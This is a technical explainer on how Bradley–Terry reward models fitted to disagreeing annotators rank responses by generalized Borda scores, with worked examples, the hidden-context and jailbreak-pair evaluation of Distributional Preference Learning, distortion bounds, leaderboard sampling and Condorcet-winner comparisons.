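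The win rate still puts individual trials in the right order, and the reversal comes entirely from how it spaces them. Let μ choose one of the three policies at random and then one of its trials. Raising a trial's score from 0.9 to 1 increases its win rate from 0.583 to 0.833, and raising it from 0 to 0.8 increases its win rate from 0.167 to 0.417. Both gains are 0.25, although the second increase in score is eight times as large.

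Badithela and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry fit to these comparisons ranks the erratic policy first, and that more data makes the wrong order look more certain. They ran six simulations of 1,000 comparisons each, using a version of the method that reports an order only when it appears statistically secure. Five reported a wrong order and one was inconclusive.

They advise ranking robots by the scores themselves, which an evaluator can observe directly. They accept that comparisons are more useful for language models, where nobody has a precise measure of quality. Calling the order wrong also assumes that policies should be ranked by mean score. If a task has no value unless the robot finishes it, the erratic policy is better, because the steady one never finishes.

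### When the opponents cannot change the order

No model with a strictly increasing link fits the three robot policies. In such a model, if the erratic policy beats the steady one 70% of the time and the steady one beats the weak one 70% of the time, the reward gap between the erratic and weak policies is the sum of two positive gaps. The erratic policy would therefore have to beat the weak one more than 70% of the time, but it doesn't. Win rates still rank the three policies in the majority order, for any mixture of the three as opponents.

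This is because the probabilities satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ w) are both at least one half, then P(y ≻ w) is at least as large as both. Every model with an increasing link satisfies it, because the reward gap between y and w is then at least as large as the gap between y and z and the gap between z and w. The condition can also hold for preferences that don't come from a reward.

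It guarantees that if P(y ≻ z) ≥ 1/2, then b(y) ≥ b(z) for every μ. To see why, compare how y and z do against an arbitrary opponent w:

- If z wins at least half the time against w, the condition applies to y, z and w in turn and gives P(y ≻ w) ≥ P(z ≻ w).
- If z wins less than half the time and y at least half, the same inequality is immediate.
- If both win less than half the time, then w beats y by majority, and y at least ties with z. The condition gives P(w ≻ z) ≥ P(w ≻ y), and subtracting both sides from 1 gives P(y ≻ w) ≥ P(z ≻ w).

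So y does at least as well as z against every opponent, and averaging over μ preserves the inequality.

The agreement is weak because b may tie two responses even when a majority prefers one to the other, as it does for the error-free annotators. But if P(y ≻ z) exceeds one half and μ draws y or z with positive probability, then b(y) > b(z). Against y, for example, y scores one half and z scores less. On a finite list where μ gives every response positive probability, b therefore reproduces the majority order exactly.

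The five annotators who ranked A, B and C violate the condition. A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 1, so the condition requires all five to prefer A to C, but only three do. A weaker condition requires only that P(y ≻ w) be at least the *smaller* of the two probabilities. Their rankings satisfy this weaker condition, but B still has the highest score under a uniform μ.

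The inequality b(y) ≥ b(z) holds for every μ exactly when y does at least as well as z against every opponent. If y does at least as well against every opponent, averaging gives b(y) ≥ b(z) for any μ. If z does better against some opponent w, then z scores higher when μ always returns w, because b(y) is then P(y ≻ w) and b(z) is P(z ≻ w). It also scores higher under any μ that draws w often enough.

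The ranking therefore depends on the opponents as well as the responses being ranked. A fourth robot policy that scores 0.5 on every trial would always lose to the steady policy, but would lose to the erratic one only 70% of the time. If μ draws this fourth policy often enough, the steady policy moves into first place. Adding the fourth policy also breaks strong stochastic transitivity, which held among the first three.

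If no two different responses split the annotators evenly, strong stochastic transitivity is also necessary for the whole order to be independent of μ. Suppose y beats z and z beats w. Independence from μ means that y does at least as well as z against w, so P(y ≻ w) ≥ P(z ≻ w). It also means that z does at least as well as w against y, so P(y ≻ w) ≥ P(y ≻ z). Strong stochastic transitivity consists of these two inequalities.

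A developer who cares only about the best response can assume less. Suk and Agarwal use a condition under which one option has the highest win probability against every opponent, while preferences among the others can take any form, including a cycle. That option ranks first for every μ. Suppose W beats each of X, Y and Z with probability 0.9, while X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 0.7. W ranks first whatever the choice of opponents, but the order of the other three depends on that choice. Suk and Agarwal consider strong stochastic transitivity arguably unrealistic because cycles occur in applications.

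Real comparison data can fail even this weaker condition. An option that does best against every opponent must beat or tie each of them, because each opponent scores one half against itself. Akash and colleagues report that MSLR-WEB10k, a dataset for ranking web search results, contains no option that beats or ties every other, so none can come first for every μ.

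## When a Bradley–Terry reward is fitted to annotators who disagree

When annotators want different things, usually no single reward could have produced their answers. A reward fitted to those answers still has a definite meaning, because it orders responses by their generalized Borda scores under three conditions:

- Both responses in each comparison are independent draws from μ.
- The fit can give each response any reward, whatever rewards the others get.
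- The best fit has finite rewards.

This result does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves it for a uniform μ, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for any μ on a finite list. Both proofs assume unlimited comparisons, which determine every preference probability exactly.

### Why the fit follows the score

Take a single pair, y and z, and let p = P(y ≻ z) and t = r(y) − r(z). Fitting makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

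−p ln σ(t) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(t))

over all pairs. The derivative of this expression with respect to t is σ(t) − p, the predicted preference probability minus the actual one.

Changing r(y) changes t in every pair that contains y. A pair of y and z has weight μ(y)μ(z), because the two draws are independent. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can improve the total, so the weighted errors must cancel:

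μ(y) · Σ_z μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0.

If μ(y) is positive, we can divide by it and move the actual probabilities to the other side:

b(y) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = f(r(y)).

This f has the same form as when the model is true, with fitted rewards in place of true ones. It is strictly increasing for the same reason, so b(y) > b(z) exactly when r(y) > r(z).

The fitted model therefore predicts the expected win rate of every response correctly. Its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong, as long as the errors for each response average to zero over that response's opponents.

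This cancellation depends on the logistic function. With another link function F, the derivative is (F(t) − p) multiplied by F′(t)/(F(t)(1 − F(t))), a factor that equals 1 for the logistic function but generally varies with t. The fit then weights some errors more than others, and the unweighted averages no longer have to match, so a normal-noise model can rank players differently from their total wins.

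The proof covers only responses that μ can return. The comparisons contain no data about any other response, so an unrestricted fit can give it any reward.

### Infinite rewards and penalties

All five annotators in the earlier example prefer B to C, but the fitted gap between B's and C's rewards is still finite. C sometimes beats A, and A sometimes beats B, so pushing B and C too far apart would worsen the predictions for the other pairs. If all five annotators put A first, no best fit would exist, because raising A's reward would always improve the fit.

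*Distributional Preference Learning* deals with such cases by adding a penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. This guarantees a single finite optimum. The condition for the best fit becomes

b(y) = f(r(y)) + (λ/μ(y)) · r(y).

When μ is uniform, the factor λ/μ(y) is the same for every response, so the right-hand side still increases with r(y) and the order is still the Borda order.

With an uneven μ, the same penalty can change the order of the responses. If λ is large, all rewards are close to zero and r(y) is approximately μ(y)(b(y) − 1/2)/λ. A response with a score of 0.9 that μ draws 1% of the time then gets a lower reward than a response with a score of 0.6 that μ draws half the time. Multiplying each squared reward by μ(y) in the penalty removes this problem, because it adds a μ(y) to the denominator that cancels the one in the numerator.

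### Correct win rates from incorrect pairs

For the five annotators and a uniform μ, with A's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The win rates they imply are wrong for all three pairs.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42.4% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 77.6% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82.4% |

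The fit predicts that B beats A 57.6% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time. But A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, B's to 140, and C's to 40. So the fit underestimates A's win rate against B by exactly as much as it overestimates A's win rate against C.

Collecting more comparisons would not help, because this fit already uses the exact probabilities. Without C, the fit would match the data perfectly and put A ahead of B by about 0.41, but with C included, it puts A behind B by 0.31.

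In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same five rankings, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C. They infer from the theorem that a model trained with a negligible penalty would return red almost every time, and they count this as a failure because a majority prefers blue. A larger penalty would weaken the effect only by keeping the model closer to its starting policy, which nobody has aligned with the group's preferences either.

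### A test on responses between 0 and 1

*Distributional Preference Learning* describes disagreement in terms of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the standard they were told to apply. Each response a has a utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. In each comparison, z is the same for both responses, and the annotator picks the one with the higher utility.

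The paper's synthetic experiment uses the numbers from 0 to 1 as responses, and z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A response a has utility a if it is below 0.8. From 0.8 up, its utility is 2a when z = 1 and 0 when z = 0. The average utility of every response a is therefore a, so the response with the highest average utility is 1.

The scores follow from the percentile reading of b. Let μ be uniform, and consider the two contexts separately.

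When z = 1, utility rises with a throughout, so response a beats a share a of its opponents. When z = 0, every response from 0.8 up has utility 0. These make up a fifth of the opponents. A response below 0.8 beats all of them as well as the responses below itself, for a total of a + 0.2. A response from 0.8 up ties with that fifth and loses to the rest, for a total of 0.1. (The single response 0 is an exception, but it has probability zero.) Averaging over the two contexts gives

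b(a) = a + 0.1 below 0.8, and b(a) = 0.5a + 0.05 from 0.8 up.

| Response | Expected utility | Win rate when z = 1 | Win rate when z = 0 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The score rises to almost 0.9 for responses just below 0.8, drops to 0.45, and then rises to only 0.55. Response 1 has the highest expected utility, but every response between 0.45 and 0.8 scores higher than it does.

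Annotators split evenly between response 1 and response 0.7, so the majority order does not rank either above the other. The two responses' scores differ because response 0.7 beats the lower responses in both contexts, while response 1 beats them only when z = 1.

The learned reward closely agreed with the Borda count and departed from expected utility. This tests the theorem in favorable conditions, since a single line of responses is easy to cover and learn. A developer who trained hard on this reward would get responses just below 0.8, losing about a fifth of the average utility available at 1.

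The loss could be much larger. If the utility in the good context were 200a instead of 2a, the expected utility of response 1 would be 100. Every comparison would still have the same result, because annotators' choices don't show how strongly they prefer a response.

No other fitting method could recover the missing information from such comparisons alone. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves this with two responses. The first has utility 0 for every annotator. In one population, the second has utility 3 for half the annotators and −1 for the other half. In another population, it has utility 1 for half and −3 for the other half. Annotators in both populations split evenly between the two responses, so their data look identical, but the second response's average utility is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second.

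The two orders agree if each response's utility is its average plus independent noise that has the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on the distribution's shape). The synthetic experiment doesn't meet this assumption because only the responses from 0.8 up have noise.

### A test on real text

The paper also fits rewards to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations, each with two candidate replies. Annotators judged about half the pairs by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness, so the standard is a hidden context. At first the reward models could infer the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful replies. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

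They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. Each pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

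These results are consistent with a single reward averaging over conflicting standards. They do not test whether it averages them the way the Borda count does, because nobody knows the replies' true scores.

As a remedy, the paper proposes *distributional preference learning*, which fits a range of possible utilities for each reply. Ranking replies by a value near the bottom of this range penalizes those that score well under one standard and badly under the other. In the better of two versions of the method, this reduced the share of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, the method treats the utilities of the two replies being compared as independent, even though the same annotator judges both by the same standard.

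### Comparing some pairs more often than others

Independent draws from μ give every response the same mix of opponents. Suppose a developer instead compares y and z with some other frequency ν(y, z). The condition for the best fit becomes

Σ_z ν(y, z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0.

Each response's predicted win rate still matches its actual win rate, but now only against the opponents it was compared with. Those opponents can differ between responses, so a single function f no longer turns every reward into a score.

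This does no harm if the Bradley–Terry model is true. The true rewards then make every term in the sum zero regardless of the frequencies, and the fit recovers them as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If the model is false, the frequencies determine which errors remain in the fit.

For example, suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the responses get equal rewards, because each wins 80% of the time against one opponent and 20% against the other.

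Now suppose the developer never compares C with A. The fit matches the remaining two pairs exactly by putting A above B by ln 4, or about 1.39, and B above C by the same amount. It predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, but C actually beats A 80% of the time. Leaving out the comparison between A and B instead would put B first, and leaving out the one between B and C would put C first.

The developer could not detect this error by testing the reward on new comparisons from the same source, because they would again contain only A against B and B against C, and the fit predicts both correctly.

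Comparing a pair less often than the others can distort the fitted rewards, even if the pair isn't missing entirely. If the developer compares C with A half as often as the other pairs, the fit puts A about 0.31 above B and B about 0.31 above C.

Ranking responses by the fraction of comparisons each one wins, without fitting a model, can give the wrong order even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. A response with reward 2 that meets only other responses with reward 2 wins 50% of its comparisons, while a response with reward 0 that meets only responses with reward −2 wins 88%. The raw fractions therefore rank the worse response first. A Bradley–Terry fit would rank the two correctly, given some comparisons that link the two groups.

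Unequal opponents can distort a fitted reward only when no single reward generates the preferences, but they distort raw win fractions either way.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm in utility. In their model, each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y, and prefers y to z with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(z))), where s is how sensitive users are to differences in utility. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, but users have different utilities, so the population usually does not follow one.

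They define an alignment method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. If both responses are independent draws from μ and there is no penalty for leaving the starting policy, the theorem says that training picks the response with the highest b. They prove that the distortion is then at most

[(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))]².

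Suppose users who face the largest possible utility gap pick the worse response 1% of the time. Then s is about 4.6 and the bound is about 5.5, so the chosen response gives at least 18% of the best possible average utility.

There is no such guarantee if the two responses in a pair are correlated. For any s, Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion grows without limit, even though every pair has some chance of appearing. They note that Borda scores are undefined without a single distribution μ, and they see no obvious way to extend the theorem. Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit a reward, still guarantees a distortion of at most about 2.3 for the same users, however the pairs are drawn.

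Independent draws can also lead to a poor choice if μ is very different from the starting policy. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called D, E and F. Let s be 5. 97% of users get utility 0.2 from D, 0 from E and 1 from F, while the other 3% get utility 1 from E and 0 from the other two. D then has an average utility of 0.194 and E only 0.03, and D beats E about 71% of the time.

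Against F, however, E wins 3.6% of comparisons and D wins 3.2%. E does slightly better because a few users like it very much. If μ draws F about 150 times as often as D or E, the comparisons with F outweigh all the others, and E gets a higher score and a higher fitted reward than D.

This matters only when training cannot move to F, which is best on average. If the starting policy almost never returns F, the penalty can keep training from reaching it. The choice is then mainly between D and E, and training favors E. In Gölz and colleagues' general version of this example, the distortion grows exponentially with s. They leave open how large it can be when μ is the starting policy itself.

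### Leaderboards

Some leaderboards rank whole language models in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and picks the one they prefer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model from these choices. Users have different tasks and tastes, so there is little reason to expect a single score per model to explain their choices.

Gölz and colleagues apply their results to such rankings. Under correlated sampling, the top-ranked model could deliver less average utility than another model on the list, with no limit on the gap. They find this worrying because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. But these are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how much the sampling has changed any actual ranking.

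One remedy is to define the intended ranking so that it doesn't depend on the sampling. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry scores that would fit best if every pair of models had equal weight and the prompts came from a fixed population.

Giving every pair equal weight is equivalent to drawing both models independently and uniformly, because comparing a model with itself does not affect the fit. The theorem therefore applies if the scores are finite. This target ranks models by their average win rate against the others on the list, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true.

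To estimate it, Sargent and colleagues divide each comparison's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment. In the cycle above, if C and A were compared half as often, each of those comparisons would count twice as much, and the three rewards would again be equal. The platform has to know these probabilities, and none can be zero.

A rarely chosen pair gets a large weight, so a few verdicts can change the result a lot. Sargent and colleagues reduce this noise with predictions from a language model judge and use the human verdicts to correct the judge's bias. In their synthetic experiments, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also prove that if the judge is imperfect, the platform must keep choosing some pairs at random to get reliable estimates at the usual rate.

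Sampling error is already a serious problem for these rankings. Sargent and colleagues report that in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the top model's possible ranks ranged from 1 to 29.

With equal weights, the target doesn't depend on how often the platform shows each model, but it still depends on which models are listed. If A, B and C were models and the five annotators had the same preferences among them, adding C would move B ahead of A on the leaderboard even with no estimation error. A company could exploit this by entering a model that its own main model beats more often than a rival does.

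### When responses share parameters

The theorem applies when each response's reward can be fitted separately. A real reward model computes every reward from the same parameters, so changing one reward changes others.

The simplest case is a *linear* reward, r(y) = θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numerical features of the response and fitting changes only the weights θ. For example, some reward models use features from a language model, and only their final linear layer is trained.

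For a linear reward, the condition for the best fit is

Σ_y μ(y) [f(r(y)) − b(y)] φ(y) = 0.

This is one equation per feature, whereas the unrestricted fit had one per response. The predicted win rates of individual responses can therefore be wrong, as long as the errors sum to zero when weighted by each feature.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates the restriction with three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward must rise or fall with this feature, so it can produce only two of the six possible strict orders and can never put the middle response first.

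If A, B and C from the five-annotator example have these values, a linear reward cannot produce the Borda order B, A, C. The best linear fit gives them rewards of about 0, −0.58 and −1.15. The linear restriction restores the majority order here only because of where the responses lie on the line.

Other feature values give a worse result. Suppose the feature measures bluntness and is 6 for the blunt answer A, 0 for the gentle answer B, and 1 for C, whose clumsy ending sounds slightly curt. With one feature, the fitted weight is positive if the feature and b are positively correlated under μ. They are here, because A is by far the bluntest response and has an above-average score.

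The fitted rewards are about 0.23 for A, 0.04 for C and 0 for B. They predict that C beats B 51% of the time, although all five annotators prefer B. Predicting the two comparisons with A improves the overall fit more than misordering B and C worsens it.

If everyone prefers B to C, an unrestricted fit with a finite optimum gives B the higher score, because anyone who ranks C above some other response also ranks B above it. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues that linear rewards can violate unanimous preferences under a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, so changing the loss within this family does not fix the problem.

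Nasipuri and colleagues cite a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that even a richer class of rewards, polynomials of bounded degree, can violate unanimous and majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that these rewards respect unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction, though they may still violate majority preferences. A developer who samples responses from a language model has little control over these directions.

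Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to each response's linear reward and minimize the total correction needed to satisfy every unanimous preference, along with every majority preference when there are no cycles. This total measures how far the annotators' preferences are from anything the features can express. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so only the linear part can be used to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalizes the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, this method produced about 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

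Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as a convenient special case, because many developers train the features together with the final layer. The theorems prove that a shared reward can reverse a unanimous preference, but they do not show how often large reward models do so.

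## When a narrow majority winner meets a broadly preferred response

A response that wins every pairwise contest by a small margin can score far below one that loses a single contest and wins the rest easily. Jamieson and colleagues give an extreme example in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*. The Condorcet winner, here called N for narrow winner, beats every other response with probability 0.51. Another response, here called G for general favorite, beats N with probability 0.49 and all the rest with certainty.

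Suppose there are ten responses, and each is compared with one drawn uniformly from the other nine. N's expected win rate is 0.51, and G's is (8 × 1 + 0.49)/9, or about 0.943.

A different μ would have to be very lopsided to put N first. Let q be the share of μ that falls on the eight responses other than N and G, and count self-comparisons as ties. When the opponent is N or G, N does better than G by 0.01. When the opponent is one of the other eight, G does better by 0.49. The difference in scores is therefore

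b(N) − b(G) = 0.01(1 − q) − 0.49q = 0.01 − 0.5q,

which is positive only if q is below 0.02. N overtakes G only if μ puts more than 98% of its probability on these two responses.

If N instead beat every other response with probability 1/2 + ε, it would need q below 2ε. The five annotators who ranked A, B and C fit this pattern with ε = 0.1, so B outscored A once C had more than 20% of the weight.

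### The case for each response

Jamieson and colleagues think G should clearly win. In their example, the options are t-shirt designs, and users choose the better of two. N is only marginally better than any other design, while G is far better than every design except N, to which it narrowly loses. They add that a response with the highest average win rate always exists, whereas a Condorcet winner may not.

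Their third reason is that small errors in the estimated probabilities can easily hide a Condorcet winner like N. If a developer collects 100 verdicts on each pair, N wins more than half the verdicts against a given rival only about 54% of the time, so it appears to beat all nine rivals in fewer than 1% of such surveys. G has the highest average win rate in practically all of them.

They also argue from the number of comparisons needed. In 2015, the best known guarantees for finding a Condorcet winner required comparisons that grew in number at least with the square of the number of options. Finding the option with the highest average win rate takes a number of comparisons that grows only in proportion to the number of options, if the best option leads every other by some fixed amount.

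This argument depends on what the developer wants to minimize. Akash and colleagues study how much a learner loses by trying inferior options while it learns. If preferences can change from round to round but the same option is always the Condorcet winner, the loss over T rounds can grow as slowly as √T. If the loss is based on average win rate, it must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), because the learner has to test options against all opponents, including poor ones. The two losses are measured differently, but the Borda winner is evidently not always the easier target.

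The main argument for N is that a majority chooses it over G. A developer who must deploy one of the two may see little reason to consider how they compare with eight other responses that nobody plans to deploy. Those comparisons matter only as evidence of how strongly annotators feel about N and G.

Suppose each annotator has a complete and consistent ranking. Then 51% of annotators rank N first and 49% rank it last, so N's narrow margins do not mean that annotators find it about as good as everything else. Everyone ranks G above the other eight responses, so the 51% who prefer N to G must also rank N above those eight. N beats each of the eight with a probability of only 0.51, so nobody else ranks N above any of them. Everyone ranks G first or second.

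These rankings strengthen both cases. More than half the annotators rank N first, which is a stronger claim than winning each contest with a different majority. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a rule *majority consistent* if it always puts such a favorite first, and the Borda count fails this test here. But nearly half the annotators rank N last.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also report the classic criticism that choosing it favors bland responses over distinctive ones that people love or hate. That criticism matters more for a short story than for medical advice, where a response that 49% of readers find worse than every alternative could do harm.

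### The same reversal between 0 and 1

In the experiment with responses between 0 and 1, responses from 0.8 up had high utility half the time and no utility otherwise. Raising the chance of high utility from 0.50 to 0.51, while keeping μ uniform, produces the same reversal on a continuum.

Response 1 is now the Condorcet winner. It beats every response strictly between 0 and 0.8 with probability 0.51, because it wins whenever utility is high. It beats the other responses from 0.8 up with probability 0.755, because it wins when utility is high and ties when utility is zero.

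The scores hardly move:

b(a) = 0.51a + 0.49(a + 0.2) = a + 0.098 below 0.8, and b(a) = 0.51a + 0.049 from 0.8 up.

Response 1 scores 0.559, up from 0.55, while responses just below 0.8 approach 0.898. Every response between 0.461 and 0.8 outscores the Condorcet winner.

If p is the chance of high utility, response 1 scores 0.1 + 0.9p, and the scores of responses just below 0.8 approach 1 − 0.2p. Response 1 therefore has the highest score only when p is at least 9/11, or about 82%. When p is between 50% and about 82%, the majority order and the score favor different responses.

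At p = 0.51, response 1 also has the highest average utility, 1.02, compared with less than 0.8 for any response below 0.8. This does not justify following majorities in general. If the high utility were 1.2a instead of 2a, every comparison would have the same result, but response 1 would have an average utility of only 0.612.

### When the two orders agree on a pair

By the definition of b, y's score minus z's score is the average of P(y ≻ Y′) − P(z ≻ Y′) over Y′ drawn from μ. The score and the majority order rank y and z the same way exactly when this average has the same sign as P(y ≻ z) − 1/2.

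On a finite list, we can separate the direct contest from the rest:

b(y) − b(z) = (μ(y) + μ(z)) · (P(y ≻ z) − 1/2) + Σ μ(w) · [P(y ≻ w) − P(z ≻ w)],

where the sum runs over every w other than y and z. The majority order depends only on the sign of P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 in the first term. If y wins the direct contest, the score reverses the majority only when z does enough better against other opponents to outweigh that term.

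The direct contest between y and z loses weight as the list of responses grows. With a uniform μ, its weight is 2/3 among three responses and 0.002 among a thousand. In a continuous space with a smooth μ, it has no weight, so the order of y and z depends entirely on how they do against other responses.

The order can still match the majority's if the responses that win direct contests also tend to do well against others. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), which studies when ranking algorithms converge to an optimal ranking, includes a *low-noise* condition of this kind. The condition requires the sum of y's preference probabilities over the whole list to exceed z's whenever a majority prefers y to z. For a uniform μ, this is the agreement criterion applied to every pair at once. It identifies the cases in which the Borda count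 recovers the majority order but does not explain why a population would satisfy it.

Strong stochastic transitivity is sufficient, but not necessary, for the order by score to match the majority order. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.8, and A beats C with probability 0.75. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C with probability at least 0.8. With a uniform μ, the order by score is still A, B, C, the same as the majority order. But this agreement depends on μ, because A does worse than B against C. B scores higher than A if C receives more than 80% of the weight.

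### What the score guarantees

Even when the two orders disagree, a Condorcet winner never scores below average. It beats every other response with probability above one half and ties with itself, so its score is at least one half, the average of b over μ.

The Condorcet winner also never comes last. If μ can draw another response, the Condorcet winner scores above one half, and some other response must score one half or less because the average score under μ is one half. If μ draws only the Condorcet winner, the winner scores one half and every other response scores less.

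The same argument in reverse shows that a Condorcet loser never comes first. If μ can draw another response, the loser scores below one half, and some other response must score at least one half. If μ draws only the loser, every other response scores above one half.

These guarantees hold for every μ, but the Condorcet winner can still rank low by expected win rate. Suppose 51% of annotators rank N first, then eight ordinary responses in random order, then a terrible response. The other 49% rank the eight first, again in random order, then the terrible response, then N. With a uniform μ over all ten, each ordinary response scores 0.549, N scores 0.509 and the terrible one scores 0.099, so N finishes ninth despite being the Condorcet winner.

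A Condorcet winner is certain to come first only if its margins are large. Suppose it beats each of the other m − 1 responses with probability at least p, and score each response by its win rate against a uniform draw from the others. The Condorcet winner then scores at least p. A rival beats the Condorcet winner with probability at most 1 − p and could beat the other m − 2 responses every time, so it scores at most (m − 1 − p)/(m − 1). The Condorcet winner therefore comes first whenever p exceeds (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds with three responses and 90% with ten. No lower threshold would be enough, because G reaches the highest score a rival can have.

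Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976), in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*, showed that the Borda count is the only rule for scoring positions in a ranking that never elects a Condorcet loser. With three candidates, such a rule can give 1 point for first place, w for second and 0 for last, where w = 1/2 gives the Borda count. Suppose 10 voters rank Y above X above Z, 10 rank Z above X above Y, and one ranks Y above Z above X. X is the Condorcet loser because it loses to both Y and Z by 11 to 10. But if w is 0.6, X wins with 12 points, against 11 for Y and 10.6 for Z.

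Rules close to the Borda count make this mistake less often. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, cite calculations for 101 voters in which a Condorcet loser, when there is one, wins 4.7% of the time with w = 0, 0.1% with w = 0.4 and never with w = 0.5. But they prove that for any two rules other than Borda, some set of rankings makes the first elect a Condorcet loser and the second avoid it, even if the first has w = 0.499 and the second has w = 0.

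### How often the two orders pick the same winner

Estimates of how often the Borda count selects the Condorcet winner depend on which sets of rankings are likely. In *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker consider three candidates and a very large number of voters who rank them without ties. They describe an electorate by the share of voters with each of the six possible rankings, and assume that every combination of shares is equally likely. The combinations form a geometric region, and conditions such as "a majority prefers A to B" or "A outscores B" divide it along flat boundaries, so each probability is a ratio of volumes.

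For the Borda count, their formulas give these values:

| Agreement with majorities | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given pair of candidates is in the same order | 131/144, or 91.0% |
| The Condorcet winner has the highest score, if there is one | 41/45, or 91.1% |
| All three candidates are in the same order, if majorities produce an order | 37/45, or 82.2% |

No other value of w does better on the first or third measure. On the second, a w of about 0.372 does best, but it only improves the result slightly, to 92.5%. Counting only first places gives about 88%.

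A different assumption changes which rule is best. If each voter picks one of the six rankings independently and at random, a large electorate splits almost evenly among them. Cervone and colleagues report that the Borda count is then the scoring rule most likely to select the Condorcet winner.

*Condorcet efficiency of general weighted scoring rules under IAC* (Diss, Kamwa and colleagues, 2021) extends the first calculation to voters who may rank two candidates equally. Tied candidates split the points, which for the Borda count amounts to treating a tie as half a vote for each. The Borda count then selects the Condorcet winner 92.0% of the time. *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (Vandercruyssen, 1999), which compares 16 voting procedures, gives a lower estimate of about 85% from computer simulations.

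These figures all describe hypothetical electorates. Annotators who judge samples from a language model compare many more than three responses, often including near-copies, and may fall into a few groups with opposing standards. A figure of 91% is therefore weak evidence of how often a fitted reward would fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

### Replacing probabilities with majority labels

A developer can make the fitted reward follow majorities by replacing P(y ≻ z) in the data with 1 if it is above one half and 0 if it is below, leaving exact ties at one half. The expected win rate of y is then the share of μ that y beats by majority, plus half the share that it ties with. For a uniform μ, this gives the same order as the *Copeland rule*, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win, counting ties as half.

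Xiao and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to majority labels follows the Copeland rule. In the example with ten responses, N wins nine contests and G wins eight, so N comes first. The fitting procedure is the same as before, but the labels no longer distinguish N's 51% from G's 100%.

A Condorcet winner wins every comparison in data labeled this way, so the fit needs a small penalty on squared rewards to keep that winner's reward finite.

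*Distributional Preference Learning* uses responses between 0 and 1 to show how sensitive majority labels can be. The table gives the scores with and without majority labels when the chance of high utility is just below or just above one half. For responses just below 0.8, it gives the value their scores approach.

| Chance of high utility | Response 1, usual score | Just below 0.8, usual score | Response 1, majority labels | Just below 0.8, majority labels |
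|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.541 | 0.902 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.559 | 0.898 | 1 | 0.8 |

If annotators' judgements shift by two percentage points, response 1's score rises from 0.2 to 1 when the developer uses majority labels, but its usual score changes by only 0.018.

Another way to follow majorities is to change the loss function. *Differential Voting* (2026) develops smooth losses based on the Copeland rule and on the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. In the appropriate limits, these losses always rank a Condorcet winner first, as the original rules do, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss does not always do so.

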